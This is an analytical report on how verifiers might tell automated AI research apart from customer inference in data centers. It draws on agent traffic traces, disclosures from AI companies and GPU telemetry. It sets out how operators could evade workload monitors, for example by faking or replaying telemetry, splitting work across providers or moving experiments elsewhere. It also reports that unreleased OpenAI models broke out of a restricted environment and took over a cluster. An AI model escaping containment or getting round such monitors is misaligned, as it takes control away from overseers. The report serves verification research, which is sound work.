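# Telling automated AI research apart from ordinary inference in data centers

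## What has to be told apart, and why inference is the hard case

An AI data center houses specialized processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that make or run AI models. Workload classification means assigning a running computation to a category, using the signals it gives off or records about it. Most people who have studied it for AI governance wanted to know which chips were making models. In 2026 a different question has become pressing, because several proposals would limit automated AI research, meaning AI research that AI systems carry out themselves. Under such a limit, an outside party, the verifier, would have to find out whether the models running in a data center are doing AI research or serving customers, and the data center's operator might want to hide the answer. This question is harder than the older one because both activities consist largely of running finished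 models.

### Training, inference and rollouts

A language model consists of weights, billions of numbers that determine which token (a word or a piece of one) the model will predict next. Training is computation that changes the weights, and each step has three phases. During the forward pass, the chips run a batch of example text through the model and record how far its predictions missed. The backward pass goes through the model in reverse and calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error. The optimizer update then shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A large run repeats this cycle over trillions of tokens, on thousands of chips that have to exchange results as they go.

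Inference means running a finished model to produce output, without changing its weights. It needs only forward passes, which come in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip reads the prompt, processing many tokens in parallel. In the second, called decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, with another pass through the model for each. To avoid redoing the work on all the earlier tokens at each pass, the server keeps intermediate results for them in the chip's memory as an attention cache. The cache grows with the conversation, and the chip has to read both the cache and the weights for each new token, so memory speed usually limits generation before arithmetic capacity does.

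Serving one user at a time would therefore waste most of the chip. Servers instead batch requests, running many through the model together and adding new ones as old ones finish. A single GPU may be working on dozens of unrelated conversations at any moment, and a sensor on that GPU picks up their combined activity.

Training leaves physical evidence that inference lacks. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around a GPU's power cable and found that the optimizer update was the most recognizable part of training, probably because memory speed limits it and the chip is less active while it runs. Inference has no optimizer update and no backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, estimate that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation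 as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as reading it. An operator can spread that extra work out over time, or do less of it, but cannot train without it.

Reinforcement learning blurs the line between inference and training. A model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. These attempts, called rollouts, are inference whose outputs go into training. For this reason, Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, separates inference at deployment from inference during training. He uses AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, to show how large the second kind can get. Before each round of learning, the current network played 25,000 games against itself, with a search at every move that called the network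 thousands of times. All of this play was inference, and the system played 29 million games before it stopped improving. Language models have moved in the same direction, and xAI reportedly used about as much computation on reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 as on the initial training. On the chip, a rollout on a coding task looks like a deployed coding agent at work, and it is part of training only because its transcript is later used to update the weights. The EU's AI Act already classifies such computation by its use, counting inference during training as training compute, as Ord notes.

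### The two halves of automated AI research

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on automating AI R&D in July 2025. The resulting report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), defines AI R&D as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, and its automation as any use of AI that speeds this work up. The report divides the work by the two main jobs at the leading companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide what deserves computing time. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and build datasets.

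A research agent is an AI system that carries out such tasks over many steps, calling tools and launching experiments. When it reads code and papers or writes plans and programs, it is running inference on a model that has already been trained. The experiments it launches are often training runs, but many are not. Testing an existing model is also inference, as is much of the supporting work that participants at the Georgetown workshop described. Companies use language models at massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions, and one employee of a frontier company had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new practice environments for reinforcement learning.

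In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) draws the same division, saying a violator would use a secret data center to run experiments and to run AIs that think through research ideas and write the code. He adds that a prohibited project needs both human experts and chips until models are good enough at AI research, after which it needs only chips. While the experts are needed, they offer a way to catch the project, because they are few (he guesses tens of thousands worldwide) and can be interviewed or persuaded to blow the whistle.

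In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examined the letter's case and found three risks plausible if automation did speed up progress. Dangerous capabilities, such as help with designing viruses, could arrive before defenses against them. Models could improve faster than their developers' means of controlling them. One company could pull far ahead of everyone else with systems that nobody outside has seen. There is little evidence that any speed-up has begun. The institute notes that independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026, and it treats a slowdown as a decision "not to be taken lightly". Scher starts from a much stronger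 premise, an international halt on the way to superintelligence, and argues that a halt would have to limit more than chips, because better algorithms and data would keep progress going on whatever chips remained.

The Institute for Progress wants pacing to work by reallocation. If automated research crossed a risk threshold that experts had set in advance, companies would have incentives to move computing power and talent from it to serving customers, new applications, or safety work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) makes a related proposal, in which shares of compute change when AI reaches an observable milestone, and acknowledges that enforcement needs a meaningful distinction between inference, safety research and capability research. The term "inference" is awkward here because half of automated research is itself inference. If a company moved its entire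 fleet from training to research agents, a verifier who only counted the chips running finished models could record the move as an improvement.

Existing rules have the same gap. The EU's AI Act singles out models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, or FLOP), and California's SB 53 and a since-rescinded US executive order set the line at 10^26. Running a research agent on a finished model adds nothing to either count, and the agent's experiments often fall far below both thresholds. Scher cites an estimate that developers worked out around half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight high-end GPUs' worth of capacity, or about 10^21 FLOP in total, a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold. He also says that ideas that work at small scale often fail at large scale, so someone pushing the frontier would eventually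 need a bigger and more visible run. Ord adds that running a model for longer can substitute for training a larger one. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might, with 10,000 times more inference on a task, perform like one trained with 10^27. Current methods hit plateaus, and he does not think regulators should drop the thresholds, but training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to what a data center full of inference can do. Internal use may fall outside the rules for another reason. Recital 97 of the AI Act, which *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) quotes, exempts a company's own model when it serves purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

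### Three tests

The question "Is this inference research or customer service?" combines three questions that differ in difficulty, and a verifier learns little about the others from a result on one.

Nearly all the published work is about telling training apart from inference. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) listed as unsolved whether workloads could be reliably sorted into training, inference and computing unrelated to AI, and whether the sorting would still work if customers tried to game it. Later experiments have sorted undisguised workloads well but have done less well against some disguises. The distinction has a physical basis, since training includes phases that inference lacks.

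The newest experiment shows why the results do not carry over to research agents. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current that a GPU draws while doing permitted work and had a monitor flag anything that departed from the recordings. The permitted work was reading prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle. A research agent does the same things while thinking through its next experiment. Even a perfect monitor of this kind would catch the training runs that the agent launched but would not flag the agent itself.

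**Agent work or chat.** In a chat, a person types, waits, reads and types again. An agent sends its output to a tool, such as a compiler or a search engine, and receives the result as new input, in a cycle that may run for hours with nobody watching. Both are forward passes, possibly through the same model on the same chip in the same batch. They differ only by degree in how long sessions last, how the pauses fall, how much the model reads for each token it writes, and what else starts up alongside. These differences may show up in hardware measurements. When Kimpson fitted the monitor to token generation alone, it flagged all of the prompt reading as foreign, so the two stages of inference look different from outside, and agents and chatbots may mix them in different proportions. Even perfectly separating agents from chat would only narrow the search for automated research, because companies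 sell millions of hours of agent work for ordinary programming. No proposal discussed here would ban a customer agent, an AI system doing multi-step work for an outside user.

**AI research or other agent work.** Suppose an operator uses the same model for two jobs. A customer that makes weather forecasts wants a faster GPU routine for multiplying matrices, and the operator's own research team wants one for training the operator's next model. In both cases an agent reads the existing code, writes a variant, compiles it, times it on a GPU and uses the result to try again. The weights and tool calls are the same, and if the two routines resemble each other, the text going in and out may be nearly the same too. Only the second job is automated AI research. This kind of research already happens. According to Google, its coding agent AlphaEvolve made the company's data centers, chip design and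 AI training more efficient, including the training of the language models underlying AlphaEvolve itself.

The two jobs differ in purpose, which depends on who asked for the work and how the result is used, not on the computation itself. Reading the prompts would settle many cases, but it could fail here if the prompt held only the code and a request to speed it up. Sorting jobs into internal and external does not settle it either, because an external customer might be another AI developer, in which case the job is AI research and the operator may not know it. A job can also change category afterwards, when somebody notices that a trick found for the weather forecaster also speeds up training.

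Workload classification cannot detect intentions. Scher notes briefly that if an agreement banned new training, a classifier could aim to separate training from inference, but that most realistic definitions of restricted research would be harder to enforce by classifying what chips do. He takes no position on what exactly an agreement should prohibit. The matrix example supports his claim about enforcement, because a realistic definition will mention aims (such as "research likely to advance frontier capabilities"), and two identical computations can have different aims.

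*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 design for recording a cluster's traffic, distinguishes whether a declared workload is correct from whether it complies with the rules, and leaves compliance to others. An operator who declares "agent session, this model, these inputs, these outputs" can be telling the truth about the computation. A verifier still needs to check the label "for a customer", and repeating the computation will not do that.

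A rule can be written so that it doesn't depend on purpose. Scher's catalog of 28 verification mechanisms includes restricting chips to an approved list of models, chosen because they cannot do restricted research. The verifier then has to determine which model is running, which is at least a question about the computation. But in the matrix example, a model good enough to speed up the forecaster's code is also good enough to speed up the operator's, so a list strict enough to stop the operator's work would also deny the service to the forecaster. Scher adds that nobody can yet reliably show that a model lacks a capability.

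### Indirect traces of purpose

The purpose of a workload may still be detectable in aggregate, though not on the individual chip. An operator that turns its data center over to research has to take capacity from other uses, and that shift should be visible in its overall compute use. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking, among other metrics, how a company divides its compute between training, experiments, internal inference (coding and research agents) and external deployment. If internal inference grows relative to external, that suggests more automation of research, whereas growth in both may just mean the company is growing. The paper rates the metric's feasibility as moderate to high because companies probably already track their compute closely to control costs. It names sorting the uses into categories as the main obstacle.

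The results of research can also be evidence of it. The forecaster's faster routine ends up in forecasting software, while the operator's ends up in a training run. Scher proposes reviewing the code of large training runs for previously unknown methods, which would catch the results of prohibited research even if the research itself went unseen. He also suggests testing models for capability gains that nothing declared would explain. He concedes that this can only prompt further investigation, because the field is bad at predicting what a given input to development will yield.

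The reply is correct but limited, and it changes what a verifier should expect to learn. Aggregate traces can show that a company's use of compute doesn't match what the company says about itself, but they will rarely show that a particular session was AI research. They are also slow to appear, since a company could do months of research before anything turned up in a training run. Most of them depend on records that the operator keeps, and how much this weakness matters depends on who the operator is.

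### Three kinds of operator

The mildest case is a cloud tenant, a developer that rents GPUs and wants to hide what it does with them. The cloud provider runs the data center and is closer to the verifier's side. In Rahman and Tajdari's account, the tenant controls the programs it runs but not the hardware or the host operating system, the layer that divides the machine between renters. So it cannot alter telemetry, the readings that a chip or server reports about itself, but it can make one kind of work look like another. It can also split its work among several providers so that each sees too little to report. Inference is easier to split this way than training, because separate agent sessions need little communication with each other. Ord expects a shift toward inference to weaken the monitoring of large data centers for the same reason.

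Another case is an established company that generally obeys the law. Scher names OpenAI, DeepSeek and Prime Intellect as examples of organizations that verification authorities would know about. Here the verifier can ask for records, place auditors on site and have the company register its research plans in advance. Scher points out that registration makes excuses harder, because either the authorities misjudged a plan the company had shown them or the company bypassed the process, which is itself a flagrant breach. The harder problems with such a company can arise without any intent to deceive. Its staff will disagree about what counts as restricted research, its chips will switch between uses during the day, and false alarms will drive away customers. Its declarations can also be sincere but wrong. The Institute for Progress recounts that in July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models broke out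 of a restricted environment and took over one of the company's own computing clusters.

A state-backed operator that controls its own hardware and software can falsify the readings themselves. Gargiulo and Kulp explain that it can report made-up values, or replay values from permitted work while running something else. They argue that improving the classifier does not help in this case, because the classifier never receives the real signal. Rahman and Tajdari accept this, and their results for such an operator are conditional on tamper-resistant hardware that protects the readings at their source and on the way to the verifier. A state can also build data centers that it never declares. Scher considers secret data centers the most difficult challenge for restrictions on research. Workload classification cannot detect them, because it applies only to declared data centers, which the verifier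 knows about and can access to some degree.

The three cases call for different settings of the same detector. Rahman and Tajdari observe that a regulator looking for covert training would accept more false positives (permitted workloads wrongly flagged) in order to miss fewer violations, while a cloud provider would rather avoid wrongly accusing its customers.

### Whether the evader knows the detector

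Researchers also disagree about how much the evader knows. In the last of five rounds of attack and defense, Rahman and Tajdari let their attacker examine the workings of the classifier built in the earlier rounds. The attacker did much better, and they call this a "disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. On this view, the well-informed evader is an extreme and unusual case that is still worth testing.

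An agreement between rival states would require the detector to be open to both sides, so an evader would not have to steal its design. A government that lets a foreign device into its data centers will insist on knowing what the device measures and computes, if only to be sure that it does not leak model weights or customers' secrets. A government accused on the basis of a detector's output will reject the accusation unless its own engineers can check how the detector reached it. The starting assumption is therefore that the evader knows how the detector works. Cryptographers have worked on the same basis since the nineteenth century, holding that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The verifier's closest equivalent to a key is its choice of when to measure and which chips to sample, which it can make at random and keep secret until it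 takes the measurement.

The argument is convincing for treaties, but it does not cover every case. A cloud provider has no duty to show its tenants the classifier it runs on them. A national regulator might keep its methods confidential, as tax authorities do with what triggers an audit. The Institute for Progress also recommends that US intelligence agencies develop unilateral means of monitoring AI compute, and the agencies could keep these secret because they would not have negotiated them with anyone.

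Rahman and Tajdari also found that the defender can recover. Once they had trained the classifier on the informed attacks, it caught every attack of a type it had seen and did better than before against informed attacks it had not seen, though the hardest of those still got past it more often than not. This helps a defender who can keep updating the detector. Under a treaty, however, both sides would presumably receive the revised detector too, and the evader would study it. The other experiments assume a less sophisticated evader. Kimpson does not test an operator who tunes its evasion to the detector, and Gargiulo and Kulp tried four fixed strategies, which they do not present as a comprehensive test. The detection rates in these experiments are better evidence about a tenant or a careless company than about a rival state.

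All of these exercises concern hidden training, where even a fully informed evader still has to run the backward pass somewhere and spend compute on any disguise. A research agent passing for a customer agent has no extra computation to hide, because both do the same kind of work with the same amount of compute. An operator who knew which habits of timing or session length a detector relied on would lose only convenience by changing them, and no physical law sets a minimum on that loss.

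## How AI research agents use a data center

To tell research agents from customer agents, a verifier first has to know how each behaves when nobody is disguising the workload. Public records of language-model traffic used to come mainly from chat services. In 2026 several groups published traces of coding agents, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed how heavily their own staff use such agents. These sources give a fairly detailed profile of customer coding agents, but the evidence on research agents is limited to one benchmark, a few company figures, and inferences from the nature of the work.

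*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) draws on the logs that two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write by default. The logs cover 4,265 sessions by 43 developers over roughly eight months. A session is one continuing conversation with its accumulated history. The agent works through each user request in steps, each made up of one call to the model and the tool calls that result. The average request took about nine steps and eleven tool calls. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten agent applications run on instrumented servers, including one that does machine-learning research. It also analyzes a day of traffic from deployed products, including 35,037 sessions with a coding agent.

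The TraceLab sessions come from the researchers' own daily work, which included building and evaluating computer systems. Some of that work, such as making model serving cheaper, would probably count as AI R&D under the Georgetown definition, although the researchers were customers of Anthropic or OpenAI in every session. TraceLab, the best public record of customer agents, therefore probably includes some AI research.

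### Long prompts and short answers

A language model retains nothing between calls, so the agent's software resends the whole history at every step, including the instructions, the model's earlier output and the results of tool calls. If each step adds g tokens to the history, the prompt at step n is about g × n tokens long, and the model has read about g × n² / 2 tokens in total. If it writes w tokens per step, it has written n × w. The ratio of tokens read to tokens written is then about g × n / (2w), which rises in proportion to the number of steps.

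In a chat of eight exchanges, each adding 400 tokens, of which the model wrote 300, the model reads about 5 tokens for every token it writes. The average TraceLab session had about 80 steps, each adding about 1,800 tokens to the history and producing about 520, which gives a ratio of about 140 by the formula. Across the entire trace the ratio was about 290 (55 billion tokens read against 187 million written), partly because a few very long sessions dominate the total and partly because sessions start with long instructions rather than with an empty history. In one production session that Chang and colleagues followed, the model read 166,721 tokens at the 261st step to write 151.

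The ratio therefore depends mostly on the number of steps, which is also where agents and chat differ most. *CacheWise* (2026), a study of Claude Code users working on open-source projects, reports that coding agents make orders of magnitude more turns than the workloads in earlier traces. In long sessions, the length of the history also follows a sawtooth pattern, because the agent's software has the model summarize the history when it nears the model's limit and then continues from the summary. This step is called compaction. Zhu and colleagues found at least one compaction in 9.7% of sessions, and in the production traffic 99% of compactions cut the history by more than 70%. An operator who wanted agent traffic to pass for chat would have to give up long sessions, which are most of the reason for using agents.

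None of this helps with the harder task of telling a company's own AI research apart from its customers' use of the same agents. OpenAI's researchers use Codex, which the company also sells, so their prompts presumably grow in the same way as customers' prompts.

Because of the same growth, the server reads most prompt tokens from its attention cache, 95.7% of them in TraceLab. The share was 97.5% after a tool result but only 84.4% after a message from the user, because servers discard the cache of an idle session and people are slow to reply. The coding agent in Chang and colleagues' production trace kept its caches for five minutes, and 59.4% of sessions lost theirs at least once. A research agent that runs unattended should have fewer pauses while it waits for people to reply, but an experiment that takes several hours will also outlast a five-minute cache, so the agent's cached share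 could be higher or lower than a customer's.

Not all agents have a high cached share, either. In the benchmark runs, the share reached 99% for Claude Code but fell to 1% or lower for a web-research application that rebuilds its prompt at each turn. Cached tokens cost about a tenth as much as fresh ones, yet they made up 59.5% of the TraceLab users' spending at list prices. Without a cache, the same work would have cost about 6.4 times as much. That expense would discourage an operator from giving up the cache to disguise agents as chat. It would not discourage disguising research agents as customer agents, because that doesn't require giving up the cache.

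### Tools, pauses and sandboxes

Coding agents mostly use tools to run commands and to read and edit files. In TraceLab, the three most common tools made up more than 80% of calls for each product. The median call took 0.3 seconds, but the 4% of calls that lasted more than a minute accounted for 85% of total tool time. Research agents also write and run code. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (The Decoder) reports Anthropic's finding that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls agents make through its public interface. A verifier who looked only at the mix of tools would therefore see programming in both automated research and ordinary inference.

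Pauses are more informative, but only to someone who can see more than the inference chips. The median coding session in the production trace was active for 20% of its lifetime. Most of its pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, and some ran overnight, as users considered a result, approved an action or went home. The inference chips do no work for a session while it waits, whether for a person or for an experiment. The two kinds of pause can be told apart by activity in the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's commands run, which is busy during an experiment but idle while a person thinks.

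Pi-AutoR appears to be the only AI research agent with public figures on its resource use. Chang and colleagues ran it on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competition problems. Some runs took several hours. Experiments took up 90% of the time, and the sandboxes, which included GPUs, accounted for more than 99% of the estimated cost. Ordinary coding agents need far fewer resources. In benchmark runs, their median sandbox peaked at about 0.8 gigabytes of system memory, though one reached 28 gigabytes while compiling and testing code.

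The contrast is real, but its size depends on the task and on prices. When the same researchers gave Claude Code six kinds of everyday task, the model took up to 90% of the time on some, and tools took up to 84% on others. A customer's agent that transforms large datasets may therefore come close to the research agent's 90% for tools. A more expensive model or a smaller experiment would lower the cost share, and the estimate includes the cost of the session's GPUs even while they are idle, waiting for the model. The session was also a benchmark run, with one agent working on set problems and no interruptions from colleagues.

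A large sandbox fleet inside an AI company may be serving training as much as research agents, because reinforcement learning rollouts on coding tasks also need sandboxes. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, and reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows.

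Many customers' agents run commands outside the data center, so it hosts no sandbox for them. When a developer runs Claude Code or Codex on a laptop, the commands run on the laptop, and the provider's machines only do inference on the prompts it sends.

### Delay, working hours and parallel sessions

Research agents can probably tolerate delay, because nobody is watching the screen. Halving the model's speed would roughly double a chat user's wait. In TraceLab, the model's own work took 41% of the time between a request and its answer, so halving its speed would lengthen the wait by about 41%. In Pi-AutoR, the wait would grow by 10% at most. An operator could use this tolerance to pack more sessions into each batch. Chang and colleagues found that moving from one request per batch to four raised each request's time per token from 7 to 30 milliseconds.

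However, running the model in slow, large batches can cost more than it saves. If the sandbox's GPUs make up 99% of the bill and stand idle while the model works, a slower model saves a little on inference but adds more to the cost of the sandbox. An operator would tolerate the delay only if it could give those GPUs to another job in the meantime. Whether research agents run in slow, large batches therefore depends on how the operator schedules its GPUs. Customers with overnight jobs can tolerate the same delay, so slow, large batches don't reliably indicate research agents.

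Time of day looks like a more promising signal. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that copies of an automated researcher could run in parallel around the clock as long as compute was available. Customer coding sessions still depend on people, and in TraceLab, waiting for the user took up 92.3% of the time sessions were open. But a data center running agents at full load at 3 a.m. might be doing research or serving customers on another continent. An operator can also easily even out the daily load by filling quiet hours with work that can wait.

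The number of parallel sessions has the same weakness. In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine Claude agents worked on one AI safety problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing findings in a common forum. *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, in The Next Web, reports that they ran for a total of 800 hours, or nearly four days each, and used roughly $18,000 of compute. Continuous work on one problem is unlike the stop-and-start pattern of the customer traces. But a software company can also run nine agents on one codebase for four days, and the parallel sessions alone would not distinguish that from AI research.

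### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the median researcher at the company used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. For comparison, all 43 TraceLab developers together used about $40,000 in eight months. OpenAI also measured how long agents ran. For every eight-hour workday of human labor, its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays, up from less than one before June.

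That last figure comes to about 25 agent-hours for each human workday. It could mean one agent per person running day and night, or three running during office hours, and a verifier would want to know which. OpenAI says that a growing number of its researchers run four or more agents at once. *How agents are transforming work* (2026), by the company's economic researchers, reports that by June the top 1% of daily users inside OpenAI were each generating more than 60 hours of agent work a day.

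In September, Anthropic disclosed that at any given moment in August its main internal platform was running about 30,000 agents on research and engineering, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* in The Business Times. Anthropic screens every action those agents take, and it analyzed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If all those decisions came from the 30,000 agents, each agent made one roughly every 80 seconds. In TraceLab, an agent working on a request made a tool call about every 23 seconds. Waiting for long experiments, waiting for people, or a broader definition of "decision" could each explain the slower pace at Anthropic.

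These figures show that internal use is heavy and growing quickly, but not how it compares with the same company's customer traffic, which is what a verifier would most need to know. Neither company says how many chips its internal agents occupy, and converting dollars or agents into a share of a data center's capacity takes further assumptions about tokens and hardware. The totals also contain no session-level data, so outsiders can't check whether internal sessions have longer pauses or steadier hours than customers' sessions.

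The categories are also loose. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and its data cover most but not all agent use. Anthropic's count combines research with engineering and, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, covers only the most-used internal platform. Internal use extends well beyond research. Between November 2025 and June 2026, median use at OpenAI rose 56-fold in the research department, 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department. A verifier who treated all internal traffic as AI research would therefore include unrelated work such as contract review.

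The model a server runs might be a better clue to internal use than its traffic pattern. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that companies often give their own staff "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request, for research and development. These versions have different weights from the public model, and a verifier might be able to tell which weights a server is running. Staff could easily remove this clue by switching to the public version and putting up with its refusals.

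### The experiment that follows the agent

Research agents should leave their most distinctive trace when they run experiments. The agent changes some training code and launches a job, which starts training on a group of GPUs. When the job finishes, the agent reads the results, which appear as a batch of new tokens in its next prompt, and after a few more steps it launches a slightly different job. A chat cannot launch training jobs, and most customer coding agents have no reason to, since they compile and test programs on CPUs. Kwon and Casper list the ability to launch training runs among the permissions that companies may give to internal systems but never to external ones.

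The pattern helps a verifier because it lets them use the easier distinction between training and inference. Agents may also leave a trace while the job runs. Monitoring runs is one of the fastest-growing uses of agents among OpenAI's researchers. In TraceLab, Codex sessions often used a tool that checks whether an earlier command has finished. This tool accounted for about three quarters of the time Codex spent on timed tool calls and helped produce a pronounced cluster of outputs only about 40 tokens long. An agent supervising a training run might likewise produce a series of very short outputs for as long as the run lasted, but so might an agent waiting for a customer's test suite to finish.

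Timing alone will not show that an agent launched a training job. A platform as busy as Anthropic's, with a billion agent decisions a month, handles about 370 a second, so every training job there starts within a few milliseconds of some agent's action, whether or not an agent launched it. The verifier has to know which session launched which job. That information is in the operator's records, and an operator who controls them can leave it out.

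Even an established link shows only that an agent is doing machine learning. A retailer's agent might train a model to forecast sales, read the error rate, adjust the model and train it again. The competition problems on which Pi-AutoR ran are closer to the retailer's work than to frontier model development, so the best measurement of a research agent arguably describes an unusual data center customer. Research can also lack this pattern of repeated training, for example when an experiment only tests an existing model.

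The table below sets the features side by side. Entries marked "expected" rest on reasoning about the work, not on measurement.

| Feature | Chat | Customer coding agent | Research agent | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt length and growth | Expected: short, growing by one message at a time | Median step reads about 119,000 cached and 875 new tokens (Zhu and colleagues) | Expected: the same, often on the same software | Agents from chat |
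| Tokens read per token written | Expected: about 5 in a short chat | About 290 across the trace (Zhu and colleagues) | Expected: similar | Agents from chat |
| Share of prompt read from cache | Expected: lower, because people pause between messages | 95.7% (Zhu and colleagues) | Unknown; long experiments outlast the cache | Agents from chat, with exceptions |
| Tool calls and idle gaps | Few tool calls; pauses come from people | About 11 tool calls per request (Zhu and colleagues); most pauses last 1 to 10 minutes (Chang and colleagues) | Experiments took 90% of the time in a benchmark (Chang and colleagues) | Agents from chat; research from customers weakly |
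| Sandboxes | Expected: rarely any | Mostly ordinary processors, often on the customer's own machine | Sandboxes with GPUs made up over 99% of cost in a benchmark (Chang and colleagues) | Machine learning from other agent work |
| Tolerance of delay | Expected: low | Moderate; the model takes 41% of response time (Zhu and colleagues) | Unclear; depends on whether GPUs stand idle meanwhile | Little |
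| Time of day | Expected: follows users' waking hours | Follows users, with overnight pauses (Chang and colleagues) | Expected: can run around the clock | Little, if customers span time zones |
| Parallel sessions | Expected: one per person | Several for heavy users | Nine on one project (The Next Web); about 30,000 on one company platform (The Business Times) | Little without account records |
| Training jobs soon after agent activity | Expected: none | Expected: occasional, among customers who build models | Expected: frequent | Research from most customers |

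Several features separate agents from chat, for reasons that an operator would pay to get around. Only the feature in the last row of the table helps much in telling research agents from customer agents, and GPU sandboxes are a partial version of it. The other differences are habits that a large customer could share.

### Small experiments, and experiments elsewhere

Scher cites Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, for the estimate that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight high-end GPUs. Barnett cataloged 36 innovations in pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) and used the original papers to estimate how much computation each one's experiments took and how much hardware they ran on. The GPUs in the estimate are H100s, the standard high-end chip of 2023 and 2024. A cap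 on computation at the total used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would also have allowed about half of the innovations.

Such work can take little time. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the original paper on the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, used 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Eight H100s running at their rated speed could do that much computation in under an hour and a half. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible amount of computation, because they were more efficient ways to do the same mathematics and needed only a few forward and backward passes to test. Some of those nine need many chips for a short time. Barnett lists ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training over many machines, at a hardware capacity equal to about 50 H100s.

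In a data center with 100,000 such chips, an eight-chip experiment uses fewer than one chip in ten thousand, so a verifier who examined 100 chips at random would have less than a 1% chance of finding it. Small job sizes do much less to hide a whole research program. If a thousand agents each ran an eight-chip job, the jobs would fill 8% of the data center, and the same check would almost certainly find at least one. The verifier would then have to decide whether that job belonged to a customer.

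Barnett's estimates of the compute that research needs may be too low. He counted experiments reported in successful papers, which leaves out failed attempts, much of the later testing at scale, and work that companies never published. He also covered only pretraining, not the recent work on reinforcement learning. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and if the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take around 1,000 H100s. However, researchers under a restriction would use less compute by running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones earlier. Barnett was studying whether caps on compute would slow progress, and he concluded that caps alone probably would not slow it dramatically. His data predate the heavy use of research agents, which could make the typical experiment larger or smaller.

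An agent running in one data center can also easily launch small experiments in another, or on a rack in an office. Little data has to pass between the two sites, since the agent sends code and receives logs and scores. Chang and colleagues found that entire agent sessions moved only tens of megabytes between their components. Scher calls a cluster of eight H100s "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters in the world.

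Moving the experiments to a second site is somewhat less convenient for the operator, but it removes the best clue available to the verifier at the first site. The absence of that clue is not suspicious, because customers' agents normally run their tools elsewhere. The inference chips would carry the same traffic as for a developer whose code runs on a laptop, with long prompts coming in, short answers going out, and gaps in between.

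## Reading the counters built into the chips

NVIDIA's data center GPUs measure their own power draw, temperature and activity. Operators already collect these readings to spot overheated or idle machines, so a verifier could ask for a copy at almost no cost. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether the readings can be used to detect hidden training. If so, a verifier could find the training experiments that research agents launch on the site, even though the agents only run inference.

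### What the counters report

The readings come from the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), a programming interface that comes with the GPU's driver. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings available on every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016. GPU utilization is the share of recent time in which the chip was running any program, and memory utilization is the share in which it was reading or writing its memory. The other seven are the amount of memory in use, the power draw, the temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the traffic in each direction over PCIe, the connection between the GPU and its host computer.

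Collecting these readings once a second did not measurably slow the work. They contain no prompts, weights or code, so an operator can share them without exposing customers' data. For the same reason, they cannot show what a job is for. The two agents in the earlier example, both speeding up matrix routines, would produce much the same readings.

Some counters are coarser than their names suggest. Utilization measures the share of time a chip is busy, so a chip that constantly uses only a small part of its circuits reads 100%, and a well-filled inference server stays near the top of the scale regardless of who is using it. One reading a second also misses detail. At the 7 to 30 milliseconds per token that Chang and colleagues measured, a server completes 33 to 143 generation steps between readings, each for every conversation in the batch. Readings a second apart can only resolve cycles of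 two seconds or longer, so the alternation of forward and backward passes in a small training job blurs, but slower patterns remain visible, such as the start of each new pass through the training data.

### How readings become a classification

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs, totaling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine GPU models ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a data center chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of which the researchers had disguised as something else. Another 352 were inference runs, mostly with language models ranging in size from TinyLlama to DeepSeek-V3. The remaining 185 did not involve AI models and included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips.

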